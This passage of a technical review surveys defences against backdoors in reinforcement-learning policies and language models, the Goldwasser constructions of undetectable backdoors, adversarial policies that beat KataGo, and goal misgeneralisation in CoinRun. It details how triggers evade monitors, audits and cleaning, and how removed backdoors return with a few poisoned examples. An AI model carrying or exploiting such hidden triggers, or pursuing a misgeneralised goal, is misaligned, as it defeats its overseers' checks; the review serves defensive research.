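The clean data must closely resemble the poisoned data for this to happen. Unrelated instructions weakened the effect, and too few poisoned examples had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

In these experiments, Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single training stage, so the results don't imply that a later clean stage would strengthen a backdoor. They do undermine the practice of vetting a dataset by training a model on it separately and looking for bad behaviour. A supplier's 5,000 number lists would pass that test but could still create a backdoor once the developer combined them with similar lists from elsewhere.

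## Can a backdoor be found or disabled after training?

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors, leaves others in place and strengthens a few. The owner of a finished policy may therefore want to look for a backdoor directly or stop it from working. When a backdoor works, the trigger changes what the policy observes, the change passes through the network, and the policy acts in a way it otherwise wouldn't. The owner can inspect each of these stages.

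### Cleaning what the policy observes

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense for an owner who has acquired a policy but lacks the resources to train another. The owner first runs the policy where the trigger never appears and records the observations. The owner then uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which these observations vary. Each new observation is projected onto those directions before the policy receives it. This removes any part of the observation that lies outside them.

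Suppose a vehicle has two road thermometers whose clean readings are always equal, such as (−3, −3) or (8, 8). These readings lie along a single direction, and projection onto it replaces both readings with their average. If a trigger changes (8, 8) to (10, 6), projection restores (8, 8) and the trigger never reaches the policy. But projection leaves a trigger of (40, 40) unchanged, because its two readings are still equal.

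The defence has a guarantee for triggers that lie entirely outside the clean directions. If the owner has recorded on the order of D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) clean interactions, where D is the number of values in an observation, the protected policy's value stays within ε of its normal value even when the trigger is present. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 100 million, so the formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning. The defence also performed well in two Atari games.

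Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, showed that this kind of cleaning works poorly against triggers that resemble normal parts of the game. They looked instead at the network's activations, the numbers its neurons pass to each other. In Breakout, the activations differed when the trigger was present, however well it blended into the picture. A small classifier trained on activations from clean play could flag unusual ones and block the action.

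A backdoor can't change a policy's action without also changing the network's activations somewhere. But activations also change when the policy changes its action for a good reason, which makes it hard for the classifier to tell the two cases apart. To use this method, the owner needs the network's weights and clean runs. The method detects a triggered step but doesn't repair the policy.

### Searching for the trigger

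An owner can also look for inputs that make the policy fail. PolicyCleanse (2023) does this for competitive games by training an opponent that is rewarded when the suspect policy does badly. If the opponent finds moves that make the policy fail, the owner fine-tunes the policy to play well against them. BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also handle triggers that are patches in an image. BIRD reconstructs the trigger by optimisation, then fine-tunes the policy while constraining its activations. SHINE uses methods for explaining a policy's decisions to find the part of the observation that causes the bad behaviour, then retrains the policy to withstand it.

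All three methods change the policy's weights. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, avoid this by treating the search as a planning problem. Their method looks for the sequence of opponent actions that maximises

Σ γ^(t−1) × (−R),

where R is the suspect policy's reward at step t. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more simulations on the branches that have done the most damage so far. The method then replays each candidate to check that it reliably causes a failure. The defender needs a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but not its weights or any clean data.

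The search found triggers more than 99% of the time in contests between simulated humanoids. In a simulated wireless network with stealthy triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points. Once the defender has a list of triggers, the same planner can run alongside the policy. When an opponent's moves resemble a known trigger, the planner looks a few steps ahead and substitutes a safer action. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%.

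Plan2Cleanse counts any sequence that leads to low reward as a trigger, so it may report an ordinary weakness that an opponent could also exploit in a clean policy. That is a false alarm for someone checking whether a supplier is dishonest, but the policy's owner would probably still want to know about the weakness.

A more serious problem is that a triggered policy can earn normal rewards for some time. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of defences that depend on reward anomalies. The icy road is an extreme case. At a discount factor of 0.9, always going fast collects more reward on average than always going slow over any trip of up to 11 steps. A search that simulated only ten steps would therefore show the roadside sign increasing the average reward.

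### Watching the policy while it runs

BehaviorGuard watches the probabilities that a policy gives to its actions. The defender first runs a clean baseline and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. During use, every step gets a drift score:

drift = ½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)²,

where p is an action's current probability and the sum runs over all actions. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores for several steps in a row, the method starts replacing the policy's action, with a set probability, by the most common action at that point in clean runs. A related test examines a whole run and combines the average score with the share of steps that have rare scores.

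The threshold is set so that about 5% of clean steps exceed it. If steps were independent, three in a row would exceed it about once in 8,000 steps. But neighbouring steps in a game or drive tend to be similar, so false alarms would be more frequent. The replacement action can also be wrong, because the method chooses it by time step without matching it to the current state.

The averages also ignore the state. Suppose half of the vehicle's clean steps are on dry road, where it always goes fast, and half are on ice, where it always goes slow. Each action then has a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every step scores 1, including a triggered fast step on ice. The method has more information to use when a policy has more actions and behaves less regularly.

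Yu and colleagues report that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, which would let an owner detect the backdoor before it does harm. In single-agent games, the drift scores were more spread out than those of clean policies. In competitive games, they were unusually concentrated, so those games need a different version of the method. The theorems behind SleeperNets imply that a perfectly trained backdoored policy need not drift in clean states, so the drift must come from imperfect training or less carefully designed attacks.

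*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) compares each step with recorded episodes instead of with an average. It collects the episodes in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an episode's reward and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is low for combinations of state and action that resemble the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. The model takes a complete episode as input, which isn't available halfway through a game, so the method inserts the suspicious step into recorded episodes and averages the resulting uncertainty.

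Guo and Huang prove that the uncertainty for normal steps shrinks to zero as clean data accumulate. A triggered step stands out only if its combination of state and action is rare in those data. Across seven games, AUROC averaged 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On backdoors that the researchers hard-coded into the policy, Neural Cleanse (an older trigger-reconstruction method) and PolicyCleanse scored close to 0.5, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878.

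An AUROC of 0.856 still allows many errors. If clean and triggered scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 77% of triggered steps would also flag 23% of clean ones. Reducing false alarms to 1% of clean steps would cut detection to about 21% of triggered steps. A system that stopped the vehicle at every alarm would need much better separation between clean and triggered scores.

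The methods differ most in what the defender must have.

| Defence | What it inspects | What the defender needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | Observations | Clean runs | Filters observations during use |
| Activation classifier (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis) | Activations | Weights and clean runs | Flags steps during use |
| PolicyCleanse | Responses to an opponent's moves | Weights and a place to play | Retrains the policy |
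| BIRD | Responses to possible triggers | Weights and clean data | Retrains the policy |
| SHINE | Complete recorded episodes | Weights | Retrains the policy |
| Plan2Cleanse | Responses to possible triggers | A simulator | Finds triggers, then replaces actions during use |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Statistics from clean runs | Flags policies and replaces actions during use |
| PolicyGuard | States and actions | A clean environment | Flags steps during use |

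### Finding triggers in language models

A language model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which gives 10^15 possible three-token triggers, too many to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the research behind Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models, narrows the search to text the model has memorised. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so a defender can prompt a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests which fragments cause distinctive patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities. It needs the model's weights, but no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

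The scanner should work less well if the model has not memorised the poisoned training data. This could happen with a pretraining backdoor that responds to ordinary text, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, because the model learns the association from many different documents.

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly directly. *Simulate and Eliminate* fine-tunes the model to give normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger. If the trigger is unknown, the method first learns a substitute that simulates its effect, then trains the model to ignore the substitute.

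Auditors can also read transcripts of a model's behaviour for anything suspicious, but this only reveals what the model did in those conversations. An auditor needs about 3/p transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a share p of them. The agents trained by Hu and colleagues issued the planted command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, so an auditor would need at least 5,000 transcripts. A monitor that checked every action would catch the first use of the command if it flagged the command as harmful.

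Auditors do better when they can examine more than a model's outputs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The objective affected the model's behaviour without any trigger, so this was an easier case than a dormant backdoor.

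### Probing a language model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic built probes from pairs of opposite answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Without any examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour, the probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts on which the *Sleeper Agents* models would misbehave from other prompts. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted those backdoors.

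A direction in a model's activations that can be used to detect a backdoor can't necessarily be used to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used six of Anthropic's questions to build such a direction in 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters, then pushed the activations along it. This disabled the backdoors no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real defender wouldn't have the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage these pushes do to a model's written answers.

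*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) helps explain why interventions of this kind can do damage. It found that a single direction can represent a backdoor, but that this direction overlaps with those a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting it therefore made the models less safe. This method, too, requires information about the trigger.

More detailed features may transfer better between backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many simpler features. Suppressing certain features reduced attack success, and strengthening them produced the planted behaviour on clean prompts. Classifiers built on these features also recognised backdoors that were absent from their training data, which suggests that at least some backdoors share a mechanism.

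### Disabling a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a Russian news report from November (Antipov, 2026), described three ways to disable a backdoor before anyone activates it. The one that requires the least comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026). The defender needs only the suspect model and ordinary training data, not the trigger or a clean copy of the model.

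Li and Kim first looked for where a language model stores a backdoor. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each word. When they undid the changes that poisoned training had made to the attention layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the backdoor still worked. Undoing the changes to the MLP layers removed it. The backdoor was also stored highly redundantly, since it survived unless they undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers.

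The method works as follows:

- Make two copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus poisoned ones with an invented trigger and bad behaviour.
- Subtract the weights of the first copy from those of the second. Both copies started with the unknown backdoor and saw the same clean data, so most of what remains is the effect of planting a new backdoor.
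- Repeat this with different triggers and behaviours, six times in the main experiments.
- Score each channel in the MLP layers by how much it changed and by how consistently it changed in the same direction.
- Reset the highest-scoring channels, then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its abilities.

The researchers also tested a restricted version for a defender who can alter only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a fixed base model. The table gives the average attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produced the planted behaviour) for five kinds of attack. CROW is an earlier defence that also uses clean data.

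| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW | New method, whole model | New method, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, hostile answers | 28.2% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion, hostile answers | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion, refusing requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion, refusing requests | 84.8% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

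The averages for hostile answers include some weak attacks. In the smaller model, two of the five succeeded less than 5% of the time even without a defence. The refusal results are a harder test of the defence, and in them the larger model kept a backdoor that worked about a quarter of the time.

After the defender reset channels throughout the smaller model, it did somewhat worse than a model that had never had a backdoor. It averaged 63.5% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 66.3%, and scored 17.6% on school maths problems, compared with 23.0%. It still did better than the backdoored model, which scored 62.8% and 13.6%.

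Li and Kim's explanation is that all backdoors share some mechanisms, which the repeated comparisons reveal. But in one of their own tests, choosing channels only by the size of the change reduced attack success from 100% to 10.3%, about as much as the full method did, while choosing them only by consistency left it at 77.0%. The consistency score mainly helped preserve the model's abilities. Using six invented backdoors still mattered, since using only one left attack success at 40.9%.

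*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with a trigger that the defender chooses, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also disables the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one backdoor can remove others, and suggests planting harmless ones during pretraining for later removal. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested this approach on agents that use tools and found that removal was broad but incomplete across 115 experiments.

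Planting the defensive backdoor can damage an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. In six configurations with adapters and a high learning rate, the planted backdoor worked every time, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell to between 0% and 8%.

### Does the backdoor come back?

The other two methods in Antipov's report make stronger assumptions. One adds specialised modules to a model before fine-tuning and steers any backdoor into a single module, which the developer then switches off. This reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, but the modules must be in place while the model trains on the poisoned data, so the method can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

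The remaining method cleans a downloaded adapter. An adapter changes each weight matrix of the base model by adding a matrix ΔW, and the method replaces this with

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, the columns of V are the input directions that carry the trigger's influence, and the columns of U are the output directions. The adapter can then neither read nor write along those directions. Antipov reports that attack success fell from nearly 100% to less than 10% without retraining.

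Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined this approach using adapters for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A simpler version also looked very successful, cutting attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. They compared the adapter's output on 12 ordinary instructions with and without an added phrase, then deleted the direction in each module that changed most. The phrase didn't have to include the trigger, since polite endings such as "thank you" identified nearly the same direction. An adapter of this kind has very few independent directions, so anything added to the prompt tends to activate the strongest one, which the backdoor also used.

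Fu and Gao then trained the cleaned adapters for one pass on just five poisoned examples. This restored the attack success rate to between 91.7% and 100% for most of the weight-editing defences they tested. They conclude that these defences block the backdoor's main route but don't erase the backdoor.

How much this matters depends on who can do the extra training. Two passes through the same five examples planted the backdoor in a clean base model with full success, so with the surviving traces an attacker needed only one fewer pass. Someone who can train the model on poisoned data doesn't need a dormant backdoor. But a cleaned model may be less resistant than a clean one, which matters if its owner goes on training it with outside data. Fu and Gao's own method deletes more directions and adds some taken from a clean adapter. With this method, attack success was zero after one pass and 43%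 after two.

Some defenses leave the adapter unchanged. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) adjusts the adapter's activations during use, and *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors about 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model and rejects prompts that cause a spike there. The adapter methods all assume that the base model is clean. If the backdoor came from pretraining, even removing the adapter would leave it in place.

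### Who supplies the clean data?

Defences that learn from a sample of normal data fail if the attacker can influence that sample. In the Daze attack, for example, the simulator shows the trigger, so an owner who records "clean" observations there may record the trigger too. Projection would then treat the trigger's direction as normal and let it through, and PolicyGuard would also classify the triggered steps as normal.

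The simulator could also hide the trigger after training. Its statistics would then be accurate, but a search for triggers could fail because the simulator controls the outcome of every trial and can return a high reward for the harmful action. Plan2Cleanse needs no clean data, but it still relies on a simulator whose results are roughly accurate.

An owner needs much less data to check a policy than to train one, and may be able to collect it on the real device. For a robot, this takes time and carries some risk, but an attacker who supplied only the simulator can't tamper with the data. Language-model developers can get clean data more easily, since they can write or commission 200 examples themselves. *Lethe* (2025) instead trains a separate model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect model to dilute the backdoor.

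Clean data also don't help much against a trigger that looks normal. Attackers who know which property a defence measures can often design a backdoor that doesn't show it, and several defences that worked against existing attacks have failed against such adaptive attacks. For example, Vyas and colleagues reported that their method of editing a trained policy's weights evaded two leading defences. Newer studies, including PolicyGuard and *Plato's Form* (2026), test adaptive attacks, but only the ones the researchers thought of.

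### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this problem can't be solved in general. They studied classifiers that a customer pays someone else to train, and gave two ways to plant an undetectable backdoor in them.

One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it gives its usual one. The attacker can activate the backdoor on almost any input by making small changes that encode a valid signature.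 A tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

A tester who reads the altered classifier's code might notice the check. The other construction is hard to detect even by inspecting the network, but it covers only certain simple networks, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts the rest. The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a hidden direction, and moving an input along that direction changes the network's answer. Even for a tester who has the complete network and its training data, telling these weights from ordinary random weights is as hard as a problem related to the lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on.

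The proofs assume that these cryptographic problems are hard, that the defender has limited computing time, and that the attacker controls the training or supplies the finished model. They don't show that someone who only poisons a dataset could do the same. No proof of the stronger kind covers a network that learned all its layers in the usual way.

The signature construction extends easily to policies, because a policy that picks one action for each observation is a kind of classifier. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must deliver a valid signature exactly. This is simple with text, which reaches a language model character by character, but much harder with a sign seen through a camera, because changes in light or angle would corrupt the signature. Such a backdoor would therefore be useless in most physical attacks unless the attacker could write directly to the sensor data.

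### Removing what cannot be detected

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the structure of the task to correct a model's answers without testing whether it has a backdoor.

Suppose the right answer is a linear function f of the input, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The defender has a suspect model h that agrees with f on 99% of inputs, though an attacker may have chosen the other 1%. To get the answer for an input x, the defender doesn't give x to the model. They draw a random input r and calculate

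h(x + r) − h(r).

If both answers are correct, subtracting the answer for r from the answer for x + r gives f(x), because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The input r is completely random, and so is x + r on its own, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model intact. Each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats the calculation 11 times with a new random r each time and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is less than one in ten million.

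The method only needs to query the model. Its guarantee depends on the task and not on how the attacker built the backdoor, so a more sophisticated backdoor doesn't weaken it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose answers are close to polynomials, and for functions that are largely a sum of a few simple waves.

Driving has no known structure of this kind. Adding a random image to a camera picture doesn't produce another road scene from which the right speed for the original could be recovered. For such tasks, an owner can add noise to observations or average over altered copies of them. This may disrupt a delicate trigger, but a large or repeated one could survive, and the policy may drive worse.

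## Why do good policies fail when their surroundings change?

A policy can fail even if nobody has tampered with its training or its sensors, because the situations it encounters in use may differ from those in training. Schott and colleagues model a task with separate parts for the transition probabilities, the rewards and the link between states and observations. Each of these can change, and so can the mix of states the policy encounters.

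| What changes | Example on the road | Is the old optimal policy still best? |
|---|---|---|
| Which states occur | Winter arrives and most trips are on ice | Yes |
| How actions lead to new states | Worn tyres make fast driving riskier on dry road | Only while fewer than one in nine fast steps end in the ditch |
| Rewards | Customers pay less for a quick arrival | Only while a fast step on dry road earns more than 1.45 |
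| How observations relate to states | A new sensor reports some icy roads as dry | It is still the best rule for the true state, but the vehicle can't always tell which state it is in |

The "yes" in the first row applies to a policy that is best in every state, which a learned policy may not be. A vehicle trained only on dry roads may also have learned to drive fast on ice, a mistake that has no effect until the roads freeze.

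The last row is an accidental version of the test-time perturbations described earlier, except that no adversary picks the most harmful observation.

A change in how the environment behaves can also change which states a policy encounters. If worn brakes make a skid happen on one trip in ten instead of one in a million, the vehicle will often be in a state that it hardly ever met in training. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this by dividing how often a state can occur under the changed transitions by how often it occurs in training. For the skid, the ratio would be 100,000. The paper proves that if the ratio has no upper limit, a learner that can only practise in the training environment may need exponentially more experience to prepare for the change.

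### What a riskier road costs

Suppose the surface of the dry road wears smooth, and the chance of ending up in the ditch on each fast step rises from 0.05 to 0.20 without anyone noticing. The value of going fast drops from 13.79 to 7.14, the same as on ice, while going slow is still worth 10. The vehicle keeps going fast and collects 6.65 less than its owner expects. Of this loss, 3.79 is unavoidable because the road is worse. The other 2.86 is lost because the vehicle follows an outdated policy instead of slowing down.

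The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a fixed policy's value can differ between two MDPs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and R it becomes

difference in value ≤ E/(1 − γ) + R γ D / (2(1 − γ)²).

Here E is the largest difference in average reward in any state. D is the largest difference in next-state probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all next states.

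On the worn road, the rewards are unchanged, so E is 0. The chance of staying on the road falls by 0.15 and the chance of ending up in the ditch rises by the same amount, so D is 0.30. With R = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 27, about four times the true loss of 6.65. The bound is useless here because no policy can collect more than 20.

The bound is loose because the usual proof assumes that another 0.15 of the probability can go astray at every step. After seven steps this adds up to more than 1, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two MDPs still share. At least 85% of the shared part survives each step, so at least 0.85^t is left after t steps. When only the transitions differ, this gives

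difference in value ≤ R ( 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − D/2)) ),

which is 11.49 on the worn road. Nobody can improve on this formula without using more information about the task, because some tasks reach it exactly. One is a road where the risk rises from 0 to 0.15, which lowers the value of going fast from 20 to 8.51. The worn road loses less because it already carried some risk.

Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from using an outdated optimal policy is at most twice the bound. This limit is 54 with the old formula and 22.98 with the new one, both above the maximum possible value of 20. The true loss is 2.86. The bounds are more useful for showing which errors matter most than for estimating the loss. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the effect of reward errors grows only in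 proportion to it. A policy optimized over a long horizon is therefore especially sensitive to errors about where its actions lead.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in a simulated value into two parts. "Response error" occurs when the simulator gives the wrong reward for the states the policy visits in reality. "State-displacement error" occurs when the policy visits different states in reality than in the simulation. On the worn road, all of the 6.65 is state-displacement error, because the reward in each state is unchanged but the vehicle spends more time in the ditch.

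### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's own errors can also take it into situations that its training data rarely covers. Expert drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so a log of their driving has few examples of how to get back. A vehicle that learns by copying the log will sometimes make a small steering error and end up near the edge. It has few examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from anything in the log.

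Suppose the vehicle errs on 1% of steps in familiar states and, in the worst case, on every step after its first error. On a 50-step trip, the first error can happen at any of the 50 steps and lead to up to 50 bad steps. The usual worst-case estimate multiplies these numbers by the error rate, which gives 0.01 × 50 × 50 = 25 bad steps. The exact average in this example is 10.9, because a late error leaves fewer steps to go wrong. The average still grows roughly with the square of the trip's length. It is 0.53 bad steps for a 10-step trip, so a trip five times as long has about 20 times as many.

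A method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") reduces this growth by training the learner on the states it reaches itself:

- Train a policy on the expert's records.
- Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
- Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
- Add the answers to the records, retrain, and repeat.

The vehicle now has examples of how to recover from the edge of the road. If it still errs on 1% of steps but one error no longer leads to others, a 50-step trip averages 0.5 bad steps. This figure holds only if the expert is available throughout training, the learner keeps its error rate at 1% over a wider range of states, and its errors are recoverable, since no expert's advice would help once the vehicle is in the ditch.

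The same problem affects strong chess networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a network that learned from games in which a program searched ahead before each move. The network picks its moves without searching, so it plays somewhat differently and reaches positions that those games seldom contain. The researchers therefore trained it further on its own games. Unlike DAgger, this training needs no expert, because the result of each game provides the reward.

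### Overestimating untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning has a related problem, since the learner has to estimate the value of actions that aren't in its log. Suppose the vehicle has a third speed, very fast, that was never logged. A neural network must estimate its value from the other two. On dry road, slow is worth 10 and fast is worth 13.79, so a network that continued the trend would value very fast at 17.58. If a very fast step earns 3 but ends in the ditch half the time, its true value is 5.45.

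The learner chooses the "very fast" speed because it has the highest estimate. If the network's estimate for that speed had been too low instead, the policy would have stayed with speeds that the log covers, and the error would have done no harm here. Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates therefore tends to select one that is too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

The error also spreads to other actions, because a learner values each action partly by the best action that seems available afterwards. One slow step now appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 17.58 = 16.82, when the correct value is 13.41.

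An online learner would soon try the third speed, land in the ditch and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't do this, which is one reason for the pessimistic estimates described earlier. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that fits this case. Its bound has one term for errors in the learned model and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. A policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour is easier to evaluate reliably but has less room to improve on it.

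### Opponents that create unfamiliar situations

An opponent can cause distribution shift on purpose. In a two-player game, the state after a player's move depends on the other player's reply, so a new opponent changes the transition probabilities. The victim still sees the true state throughout, and the opponent makes only legal moves.

In 2020, Gleave and others studied such opponents in contests between simulated humanoids. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that opponents in these robotics tasks can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. But the humanoids were less capable than people, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill.

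Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run this network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, although training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and trained another adversary.

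The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 test games when KataGo didn't search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of games against the version without the rule about passing when that version examined ten million positions per move.

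Amateur players can beat both adversaries, so the adversaries don't win by being good at Go. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. An idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real self-play mostly produces positions that two copies of the same program would reach, and positions with the winning rings were apparently too rare for KataGo to learn how to respond.

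### Can training remove the weakness?

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developer already used, which was to start between 0.08% and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind caused the vulnerability. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

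| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Offers two stones as bait | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
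| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defended programs still lost many games, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the programs didn't transfer what they had learned from one to another.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Each new defender soon beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many the defender could train against. An attacker needs to find only one attack that works, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender.

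Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because the vision transformer had the same weakness. They suggest that training against more varied opponents might help.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found further limits outside Go, in games with more than two parties. Victims retrained against three fixed adversaries never settled on a stable policy and got worse at their normal task. CAMP, the training method for certified robustness to false observations, had no effect on these attacks.

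In cooperative games, the usual form of adversarial training can fail for a different reason. An adversary trained only to reduce its partner's reward will sabotage the game, and then nothing the partner does can succeed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that the partner learns nothing useful this way, and proposes training against adversaries that don't act against their own interests in the game.

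It's unclear how vulnerable the newest Go programs are. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) ("With a two-stone handicap, the top-ranked Korean player beats AI"). But he had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by protecting his lead, so we can learn little about exploits from the match.

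In August the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotically, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) ("Eight-time Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI") reported the remark but included no game records. His description fits the earlier research, in which human experts reproduced several of the attacks, but it is weak evidence about any particular program.

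### Policies that competently pursue the wrong goal

A policy that meets an unfamiliar situation may stop working, like a robot that gets stuck in a corner. Or it may keep its skills but use them for something its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second case goal misgeneralisation and gives the first experimental demonstrations of it.

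The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

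The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so both earned the same reward. The vehicle that trained only on dry road had the same problem.

Even after an agent fails, it can be hard to tell which goal it learned. In CoinRun, the agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts of the learner had apparently learned different wrong goals.

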